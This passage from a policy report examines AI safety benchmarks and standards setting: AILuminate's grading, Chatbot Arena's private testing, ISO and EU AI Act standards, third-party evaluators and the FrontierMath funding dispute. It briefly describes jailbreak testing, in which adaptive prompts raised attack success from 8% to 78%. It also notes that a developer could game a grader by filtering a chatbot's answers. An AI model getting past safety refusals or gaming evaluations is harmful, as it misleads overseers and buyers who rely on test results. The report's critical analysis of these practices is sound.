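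Patel's account shows that inaccurate claims and unusable instructions persisted in the United States after the reform, but it doesn't show whether they became less common. EUCLEAK is poor evidence against the 2014 rules, because the affected chips went through the deep evaluations that those rules mostly left to European agreements. It is stronger evidence that a flaw can survive repeated evaluation at the highest levels. None of the reforms stopped vendors from choosing which laboratory evaluated their products.

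Researchers could run a better test with existing data. They could take vendors that had firewalls certified both before and after the shared profile came into use, and compare the flaws reported in each product during its first few years. Using the same vendors would remove some of the differences in popularity and product type. The Brno team updates its data weekly and publishes it for free.

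## MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum

The industry consortium MLCommons runs its AI safety test itself, so developers can't choose a lenient laboratory as Common Criteria vendors can. However, the firms it grades help to design the test. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the largest AI developers, publishes guidance on testing models for dangerous abilities but doesn't grade developers.

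### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

MLCommons grew out of a project that measured how fast computers train and run AI models. Its safety benchmark, AILuminate, measures how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer to someone who asks for one. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which covers twelve hazards. Five are physical: violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons such as nerve gas or anthrax. The others are non-violent crime, defamation, hate, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as health and law.

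For each hazard, a written standard separates acceptable from unacceptable answers. A chatbot may explain what nerve gas is but may not help anyone make it. Medical advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, even if the advice is wrong, because raters don't check its accuracy.

MLCommons bought 24,000 English prompts from outside suppliers and divided them at random into two sets of 12,000, with 1,000 prompts per hazard in each. Developers can practise on one set. MLCommons has published a tenth of it and supplies the rest on request. It keeps the other set secret and uses it to determine the official grade. Some prompts ask for harmful help directly, while others use a simple pretext, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. None simulates an expert who changes tactics after each refusal.

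Human raters can't read 12,000 answers for every chatbot, so several language models judge them together. MLCommons trained some of these models on answers that three people had each labelled, using the majority label. It doesn't reveal which models it uses or how it combines their judgments. A developer with a copy of the grader could use it to filter a chatbot's answers and get a perfect score without making the chatbot perfectly safe.

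A chatbot's score is the percentage of its answers that the grader marks as violations. MLCommons compares it with a reference score, which is the worse of the scores of the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Suppose the reference is 240 violations in 12,000 answers, or 2%. A chatbot with 100 violations has 0.42 times the reference rate and gets Very Good, while one with 400 has 1.67 times the rate and gets Fair. Only the top grade has a fixed threshold. The results below are from MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*.

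| Grade | Violations | Systems in the version 1.0 results |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of answers | None |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference rate | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini; Mistral Large and Ministral 8B with output moderation |
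| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | Mistral Large and Ministral 8B without output moderation |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | OLMo 7B |

"Good" therefore means about as safe as a well-behaved small open model. The reference should improve over time, making the grades harder to earn, but a buyer who sees only the word "Good" may take it as an absolute judgement. The two Mistral models moved up a grade with output moderation switched on, so a grade applies to the whole system, not just the model.

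#### What the grader's mistakes do to the grades

MLCommons tuned the grader to miss as few violations as possible, so it also flags many harmless answers. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it affects the grades much less because the reference score has the same bias. However, adding a similar number of false alarms to both scores changes the ratio between them.

Suppose the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. If a chatbot violates the standard in 0.8% of its answers and the reference does so in 2%, the ratio is 0.4 and the chatbot should get Very Good. The false alarms raise the two rates to about 1.8% and 3%, so the ratio becomes 0.6 and the chatbot gets Good. A chatbot that violates the standard in 6.5% of its answers has a ratio of 3.25 and should get Poor, but its measured ratio is 2.5, which is Fair. False alarms push grades towards the middle, which makes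 the worst systems look better than they are. At that error rate no chatbot could get Excellent, because even a flawless one would have a measured violation rate of 1%.

The 1% figure is invented, but Ghosh and colleagues warn that a system's margin of error can span more than one grade. The published grades don't show that margin.

#### Results under attack

Version 1.1 added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* also lists Chinese and a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a chatbot's refusals. It reports 109 models tested across the benchmark family. The systems named in the table date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them.

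In its jailbreak tests, MLCommons found that all 39 models did worse under attack than on the ordinary safety benchmark. A small study for version 1.0 had already suggested that fixed prompts understate the danger. When PRISM Eval, a testing company, let a program adjust its prompts after each attempt, the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that three systems were graded Very Good and none Excellent, but it withholds their names. MLCommons treats this as normal for a benchmark still in development. One reason to withhold names is that a draft test may be unfair to particular systems. But buyers learn only that every model gets worse under attack, not which ones get much worse.

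### The firms that help write their own test

The working group that designs AILuminate is open to anyone. Eight sub-groups with volunteer leaders worked on version 1.0, and the group decided on the hazards and other design questions by consensus. MLCommons' contractors made most of the business and infrastructure decisions. One of the group's three chairs works at Google and the other two at universities. MLCommons is a non-profit membership organisation, registered under the US tax provision for trade associations. Its board has members from universities and from small and large companies. Sponsors help pay for AILuminate.

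MLCommons lists the organisations whose staff have taken part, including universities, NASA and the research institute RAND. The list also includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which made ten of the 15 systems in the table. All ten got Good or better. The three systems with lower grades came from Mistral and the non-profit that makes OLMo, neither of which is on the list.

This pattern isn't evidence of favouritism. MLCommons included OLMo as a control because OLMo's makers had done less safety training, and the large firms spend heavily on refusals. The firms are more likely to have influenced what the test leaves out. Version 1.0 omits expert attackers, long conversations and inaccurate medical advice, and testing with expert attackers, at least, would have made the results worse. Ghosh and colleagues list these omissions and concede that the group held no public comment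 period, which the IETF and W3C both have. The jailbreak benchmark has begun to address one of the omissions.

Sponsors could choose whether to have their systems included in the first results. MLCommons tested systems from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI regardless, because of public interest, but a smaller sponsor that expected a bad grade could leave its system out.

#### MLCommons' safeguards

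MLCommons has rules against gaming the test. A developer may not tune a chatbot to refuse every question on the twelve subjects. A firm that advertises a grade must offer the public a system with the same weights, instructions and filters that MLCommons tested, and may have to declare periodically that it is complying. A firm that breaks the rules can lose the right to use the benchmark's name, face a public correction, or be banned permanently. MLCommons would have to impose these penalties on firms that take part in its own working group, and there is no well-known case of a ban.

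The paper on version 1.0 includes a checklist of ways the benchmark could mislead people and records which remedies MLCommons adopted. Publishing this is unusual and useful. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) developed the idea into a method for scoring any benchmark, starting from faults MLCommons' own team had found in an earlier version of AILuminate.

One risk on the checklist is that the hidden prompts could leak. Many chatbots run only on their developers' servers, so MLCommons has to send the prompts there, and the developer could keep a copy. MLCommons holds reserve prompts that it can swap in. The checklist also lists a tight limit on the number of evaluations per developer, but marks this remedy as not adopted.

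### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website started in 2023 by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, ranks models by public vote. A visitor asks a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site converts the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings. AI companies have often cited their Arena rankings when launching models.

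In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the site let some developers privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish the score of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to the release of Llama 4.

Picking the best of several scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 identical models each receive a rating with a typical random error of ten points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points above the true value. Singh and colleagues saw this kind of random error when they submitted the same model twice under different names and got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069.

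They also found that the large developers got more data from the site. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models shared about 30%. To test how much the data helped, the researchers trained a model on different mixtures. It won 23.5% of its comparisons on a related automated test when trained with no Arena data, and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Its general knowledge did not improve to match, so it had mostly learned what Arena voters like.

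LMArena, which runs the site, replied that it had publicly described its testing of unreleased models in 2024 and that any developer could request such testing. It said that a developer who submitted fewer versions than another had not been treated unfairly, and that the effect of early luck soon fades because a published model keeps collecting new votes. It also objected that the training experiment used an automated judge instead of human voters, and that the paper understated how much exposure open models received.

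LMArena is right about luck, but Meta's 27 versions were presumably not identical, and a developer that picks the version voters like best keeps that advantage however many votes come in later. The offer was also of little use to a small developer that didn't know about it or couldn't afford to build 27 versions. Singh and several of the other researchers worked at Cohere, a Canadian company whose models compete in the ranking, so they too had an interest in the result.

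The Llama 4 launch is independent evidence for their main point. In April 2025 Meta advertised second place in LMArena's ranking for a version tuned for conversation. The version the public could download came in 32nd when the site added it a few days later. The site tightened its rules, saying that Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena expected. LMArena has since become a company that raises money from investors and sells evaluations to AI developers, so the firms in its ranking are now also its customers.

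MLCommons' rules would have forbidden Meta's advertisement, because the advertised system and the released one were different. Luck also matters less in AILuminate, because with 12,000 answers, a chatbot that violates the standard 2% of the time will almost always score between about 1.7% and 2.3%. But a developer able to test many versions in private could still choose the one that best fits the test, and the checklist shows that MLCommons had not prevented this.

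### From a consortium to an ISO standard

MLCommons also wants its methods in formal standards. ISO and IEC's joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, is writing a series on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42119. After an SC 42 meeting in Sydney, MLCommons announced that two parts had advanced to publication. Part 2 covers testing techniques through the life of an AI system, and Part 3 covers verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation. Both cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. These citations don't oblige anyone to run AILuminate, but they let MLCommons tell buyers that ISO standards refer to its work.

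Part 8 could matter much more, because it will cover how to assess chatbots and similar text systems, including their safety. MLCommons says it is contributing to the part's guidance on what makes a good benchmark. Work on the part began on 12 September 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German national body. In mid-2026, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* still listed it at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project, although a working group had prepared a draft. Publication before 2027 is unlikely.

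ISO plans to issue part 8 as a technical specification, which it uses for subjects where methods are still changing. Approval takes two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and there is no enquiry ballot. Countries outside the committee therefore won't have a vote on part 8, but they also can't dilute the objections of those doing the work, the way they did with Office Open XML.

Singapore proposed part 8, and its agencies hosted the April 2026 SC 42 meeting that considered it, as IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reported. More than 35 national bodies attended. One of the host agencies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, owns the AI Verify Foundation, which helped MLCommons develop AILuminate. Singapore and MLCommons, which contributes to part 8, therefore share an interest in benchmarks that resemble their own.

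People who have built a benchmark are well qualified to write about benchmarks, and neither party can pass the text alone. The danger, as the tachograph case showed, is that drafters write requirements that fit the products they already have. Part 8 could, for example, require a benchmark to report a margin of error with each grade, which AILuminate's published grades don't include. Delegates who don't work on AILuminate are more likely to ask for that requirement.

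MLCommons is also contributing to ISO/IEC 42003, a guide to applying the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. It wants the guide to show how to use benchmarks throughout a system's development and operation. This could bring some testing into a certification process that now has none, but guidance doesn't add requirements, so a company could still be certified without a benchmark result.

MLCommons urges people to take part in setting standards because "standards are made by those in the room." They can join through their national body or through MLCommons's own working group. The working group is easier for a university researcher to join, but large AI developers help to fund and staff MLCommons.

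### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, listed advancing technical evaluations and benchmarks among the Forum's purposes. The Forum later announced that Amazon and Meta had joined. According to its *Our mission*, members' fees fund the Forum, and an operating board of their representatives oversees its executive director. The Forum concentrates on severe risks, such as help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and with advanced cyberattacks.

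Only companies that build or deploy frontier models can join the Frontier Model Forum, which defines these as models that outperform every model that has been widely deployed for at least a year. The Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to publish their guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, show that their safety reviews can delay or stop a release, support third-party evaluations, and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. Evaluators, universities and customers can't be members, so the Forum is more closed than MLCommons or any of the older bodies, except perhaps the committee that handled Dual EC at X9.

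These criteria are the Forum's strictest requirements. A company must have a process, but the criteria don't specify which tests it must run, what result would be too dangerous, or who should check. A company could meet all of them and still release a model that another member would have held back.

The Forum publishes advisory issue briefs and technical reports. Its 2025 reports on capability assessments and on thresholds describe how members test for dangerous abilities with question sets, attempts by experts to misuse the model, and trials that compare people working with and without it. They also explain that a company sets a threshold by deciding in advance which ability would require stronger protection, and then tests whether the model has that ability. Each company chooses its own thresholds and tests, and decides when the evidence is strong enough.

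In 2025, OpenAI's policy called for stronger safeguards once a model could give "meaningful" help to a novice trying to make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's policy used similar language about a model that could "significantly" help people with basic technical training. If both companies ran the same trial, and 20% of novices with the model completed a laboratory task against 10% without it, one company could call the doubling significant and the other could reply that 80% still failed. Both responses would be consistent with the Forum's guidance.

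The Forum says that, as safeguards, it doesn't lobby, works with governments, academics and civil society, and admits only companies with a record on safety. It also runs a fund for outside safety researchers. These are reasonable commitments, and a common vocabulary helps when companies describe similar tests in different words. But the members pay for the organisation and govern it, and its guidance is about them. None of the commitments gives an outsider a way to object to a report before it comes out or to appeal afterwards, whereas Bernstein did get a correction to the record at the IETF.

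### The plan for a stronger body

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with two other Forum members, Anthropic and Google, on a new self-regulatory body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

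According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, in Chinese), the planned body would support outside tests of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, define how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not settled whether the body would test models itself or who could join. Auditors are already in demand. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a White House deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire them.

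The plan is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by them. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules, and the law requires most brokers to belong. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had wanted federal oversight too, but went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Without federal oversight, a developer that dislikes a finding could leave, and nobody could overrule the members if they wrote rules that suited themselves.

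The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who expected most of the money to come from industry because testing needs expensive computers and scarce specialists. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His company competes with them, but it is fair to ask who gets to write the rules. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to face the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later. If they have no part in drafting the standards, they will be in much the same position as the banks that joined the work on TLS 1.3 late.

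## European standards for the AI Act

Unlike the authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning, European AI standards would have a law behind them, the AI Act of 2024. But the European Union still lacks most of the standards companies need to apply the Act. The Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets public benefits. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but gives no figure or test. The EU asked two standards bodies to supply such details.

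### How a standard gains legal force

Since 1985, EU product legislation has stated essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission explained how this works for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The Commission starts by sending a formal request to a recognised standards organisation. For the AI Act it chose CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. They had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. National bodies appoint experts to its working groups, and the experts write a draft. Anyone in a member country can comment during a public enquiry, after which the national bodies normally hold a formal vote.

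The Commission then uses a checklist to assess whether the standard agrees with the law, is clear enough to rule out arbitrary choices, and has tests that other people could repeat. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and the presumption of compliance takes effect. If the standard fails, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", though in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. The European Parliament and national governments can still object after citation.

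This review gives the EU a second chance to catch a bad standard, provided its staff understand the subject. NIST had the same chance with Dual EC but had no elliptic-curve specialist. The Commission says it has the expertise, citing about a dozen officials who reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025. Seven officials also observe JTC 21, where they explain the law to the experts but don't draft the standards.

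The Commission's request covers the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The table takes its numbering from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. Its progress information comes from a report in the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces with a JTC 21 task group.

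| Duty | Standard | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Open for public enquiry |
| Risk management | EN 18228 | Experts working through more than 400 requests for reconsideration |
| Data quality | EN 18284 | Working draft still to come; group asking for contributions |
| Bias | EN 18283 | Working draft still to come |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | EN 18229, part 1 | Enquiry due in January 2026 |
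| Accuracy and robustness | EN 18229, part 2 | Enquiry due in February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | EN 18282 | Experts rewriting it after the Commission's review |
| Conformity assessment | EN 18285 | Draft due that month |

The request does not cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, whose developers have separate duties under the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these developers can initially rely on a code of practice that the Commission has endorsed. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting developers and other groups. The Act also requires developers to evaluate the models that pose the greatest risks. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the EU was then the only jurisdiction to require such evaluations, and that no standards for them existed.

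### Eighteen months late

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, with a deadline of April 2025. In April 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that CEN and CENELEC expected to finish in 2026. The Commission then replaced the request with one that matched the final law. Slides presented to the Council of the EU give the new deadline as August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to take effect. Even if the committee had met that deadline, companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards.

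CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the two organisations' technical boards adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft could skip the formal vote. The boards hoped to have the standards by the end of 2026. These measures save time but reduce scrutiny. The formal vote is a national body's last chance to oppose a text, and repeated ballots at ISO gave sceptical delegations time to question Simon and Speck.

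The legislature also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that these duties should apply only once standards and other support were available. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the law as adopted, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, sets the date at 2 December 2027 for systems in eight listed areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. High-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, has until August 2028. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the delay gave the EU more time but did not fix this.

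CEN and CENELEC approved the quality management standard, EN 18286, in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, records the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 14 October, eighteen months after the first deadline. In July, all the other standards in the table were still in development, and JTC 21 had rearranged EN 18229 into separate parts on logging, transparency and human oversight.

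EN 18286 specifies how a provider should organise its work on AI systems. It is closer to a management standard than to an AI evaluation standard, so a provider that follows it still needs to find its own way to measure accuracy or bias.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI work, was unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty, because the standard and the Act define "risk" differently and give management systems different purposes. The standard had been available since 2023, and adopting it would have saved time.

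ISO's management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. In the Act, risk means the probability and severity of harm, including harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a bank's lending software wrongly rejects some applicants from one ethnic group. The bank might accept the likely complaints and lost business. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants matters even if the bank loses nothing. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for organisations to consider how their systems affect people, but it leaves them considerable freedom to set their own objectives.

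The British standards organisation BSI (2026) compared the AI Act's quality management requirements with existing standards. It found that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, covers the compliance strategy that the Act requires, including how a provider will carry out conformity assessment.

JTC 21 still put ISO/IEC 42001 forward for adoption as a European standard. A company may find it useful, but a buyer could easily mistake a certificate for evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission's refusal was sensible, because accepting the standard would have given companies a legal presumption of compliance based on a document written for another purpose.

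### Who sits on the committee

About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to ETUC. Civil society groups included the consumer group ANEC, the children's rights group 5Rights, ETUC itself, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. Staff of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, came as members of national delegations.

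Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported on the committee in January 2025 and complained to the Ombudsman that July. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work and that Big Tech had too many seats. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients.

The European Commission replied with the results of a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness task group launched in March 2025. In the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The reply does not include the number of respondents. The results are on a platform that only participants can use, and its membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. Outsiders therefore have no official list they can use to check either side's claim.

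Both claims could also be true. An "independent" consultant may work for a technology company, and a company may have staff in several national delegations. The number of seats is also weak evidence of who does the drafting. In the Do Not Track group, companies could spare far more time for the work than privacy advocates could.

The EU pays some groups to take part in standards work. Its average annual grants, which cover all subjects and not only AI, are €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental group ECOS, €366,000 for ETUC, and €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms. Small Business Standards also chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, so large companies don't hold every important position. However, ECOS seems only to monitor the AI work, and a Commission evaluation found that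 long projects, the cost of taking part and a lack of expertise still held these groups back. The groups can comment on a text, but only national bodies vote on it.

#### Rules that keep affiliations private

CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal the identity or affiliation of anyone who speaks in a meeting without that person's consent. Their rules also restrict working documents to the organisations involved. Nobody outside JTC 21 can look up the employers of people who support a draft on bias, as Bernstein could for supporters of the ML-KEM draft at the IETF.

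The Commission argued that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude companies that make AI systems. The committee needs people who have built such systems, which is a good reason not to copy those rules in full. But this doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, because a company's engineer can declare an employer and still take part.

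The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Two days later, its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness. The Commission may soon have an opportunity to respond, since it has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012 (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026).

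### Paying to read the rules

CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards, as ISO does. DIN (2026), the German national body, offered the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. At that price, one document for each of the eight duties in the table would cost about €1,200 in total.

Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged this practice after the Commission refused to give them copies of harmonised standards on toy safety. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in their favour. The court found that harmonised standards form part of EU law because they have legal effects, and that the public interest in reading them outweighed the commercial interest in their sale.

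The ruling obliges the Commission to disclose a standard on request, but doesn't require CEN and CENELEC to give away all their documents. The Commission also argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. On that view, the ruling doesn't apply to drafts, minutes or lists of participants. The European Ombudsman noted in a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also require disclosure of those documents.

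Outside researchers can do the most good before the text is final, as Cremers and colleagues did with TLS 1.3. If a researcher finds a flaw in the method for measuring bias only after the standard is cited, they will have to persuade the committee to revise a text that companies already follow.

### Conflict of interest or immature science

A company that dislikes the Act's duties could gain from slow standards, as advertisers gained from slow talks on Do Not Track. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 strengthened this incentive by tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards. But the committee had missed its first deadline seven months earlier, when companies still expected the duties to apply in August 2026 with or without standards. A company without standards to follow would have had to justify its own methods, so most companies had a reason to want the standards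 on time, even if they wanted them to be lenient.

According to ETUC, the Commission blamed the delay on a shortage of technical expertise. The Commission is hardly neutral, since it set the deadlines, but the state of the drafts supports its explanation. The first standard to appear covered management procedures, which other industries have written for decades. The drafts on data and bias, which require agreement on what to measure and how, were much further behind. The Commission's February 2025 review found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail and with how they fitted together.

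Research on testing general-purpose models suggests the same. Paskov and colleagues cite studies in which rewording a benchmark question substantially changed the results, and one in which results varied across ten runs of the same evaluation. They also describe Meta's tests of whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests, which did not account for the possibility that a user could cheaply remove the model's safeguards by further training. They warn that a rigid standard could do harm because methods change so quickly, and propose that a group of independent researchers keep standards up to date. Most high-risk systems are narrower and easier to test than Llama 3, so this is only indirect evidence about JTC 21's drafts.

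The schedule was also unrealistic. The first deadline came nine months after the Act's publication, and the committee had begun its work from a draft of the Act that later changed. Immature methods and a short timetable explain the delay better than obstruction by companies does, though the confidentiality rules make obstruction hard to rule out. If JTC 21 published the 400 requests on risk management with the senders' affiliations, readers could check whether most came from companies that stood to lose from the standard.

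Conflict of interest is more likely to affect what the standards require. People who understand a subject have more influence when few others do, as the United States did at ISO over Dual EC. Many of the people who understand AI systems work for the companies that sell them.

### When no test is good enough

A committee that cannot agree on how to show that a kind of system is safe can publish a standard with no method for assessing it, rather than settle for a weak test. If the law makes the standard compulsory, developers cannot legally sell such a system until somebody finds better evidence. At the W3C, by contrast, disagreement left advertisers free to keep tracking users.

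The AI Act applies this pressure only in part, because its harmonised standards are voluntary. For example, the Act classes software for detecting lies in asylum interviews as high-risk. The experts might agree that no test can show that such software works, and leave it out of the standard on accuracy. A company selling the software would lose the presumption of conformity, but it could still assess its own product under the Act and declare its evidence sufficient. A regulator would have to challenge that declaration later.

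The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. If no harmonised standard or common specification exists, the provider must go to a notified body, an independent assessor that a national government has approved. The lack of a standard could then block a product in practice, because the assessor could refuse evidence that the committee's experts could not agree on.

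The EU postponed the duties when the standards ran late, which weakened even this safeguard, because a missing standard puts pressure on a developer only once the duties apply. JTC 21 now has until December 2027 for most uses, but companies also have reason to think the EU may postpone the duties again if the committee fails to agree.

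## Third-party AI evaluators and the US government's role

Unlike the EU, the United States has no federal law that requires developers to evaluate their riskiest models, and outsiders who test American frontier models usually do so by agreement with the developer. The two sides settle who pays, how much of the model the evaluator can examine, and who approves what the evaluator publishes.

### What evaluators agree to

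METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures how long and complex a task AI agents can complete, is funded by donors. It takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it accepts free access to models and computing credits. It still isn't fully independent, because it needs the developer's permission to test the next model before release. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI had shared sensitive information under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. METR said no developer had held that power over its other reports.

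Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that can't be trusted, depends less on access. In a comment under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, one of its staff wrote that losing its official relationships with developers would be a "bummer" but would not threaten its existence. Such an organisation can criticise developers with less risk to itself, but it learns less about their unreleased models.

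Clients choose and pay commercial assessors, as they do Common Criteria laboratories. Desai (2026), chief executive of one such assessor, the cybersecurity firm Schellman, argues in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal* that these firms can still be independent if they disclose commercial relationships before the work starts, use defined criteria and submit to outside quality review.

Governments test models too. The United States does so through CAISSI, a centre at NIST, and Britain through its AI Security Institute. Both rely on voluntary agreements with developers, but they can test a model without one if anyone can download its weights. CAISSI's latest news includes an assessment of one such model, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

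| Evaluator | Who pays | How it gets access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors | Developer's agreement | METR, though OpenAI had to approve the GPT-5 report |
| Schellman | The company under assessment | Contract | Usually the client, who receives the report |
| CAISSI | US taxpayers | Voluntary agreement, or open weights | The US government |
| AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | Voluntary agreement, or open weights | The institute, which keeps some results confidential |

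Developers also use outsiders for different purposes. The Frontier Model Forum describes some assessors who use a different method to check whether a developer's safety conclusions hold up, and others who supply expertise or extra staff during busy periods. The second kind of work does little to check the developer's claims. A customer who reads that third parties tested a model can't tell which kind of work they did.

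#### How much the evaluator can see

Most outside testers have black-box access, meaning they send prompts and read the answers. CDT (2025), commenting on a draft report by California's AI working group, cited research by Stephen Casper and others which found this insufficient for a rigorous audit. If a model declines to explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium, for example, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it. Testing a version without the trained refusals would answer that question, and being allowed to train the model further might too. Records of the training data could show whether the model had already seen the test questions.

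Researchers who test a model without an invitation have the least protection. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* says that people who look for flaws in ordinary software have established reporting channels, legal protections and sometimes cash rewards, while people who test general-purpose AI mostly don't. EFF sought similar legal protection from W3C members for research on copy-protected video but didn't get it.

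### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that developers couldn't train on them. The leading models of the time solved fewer than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark.

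OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems said they hadn't known this. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding or its access to the data until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He also said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

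Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had downloaded the problems long after it had finalized o3's training data and had not used them to guide the model's development. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

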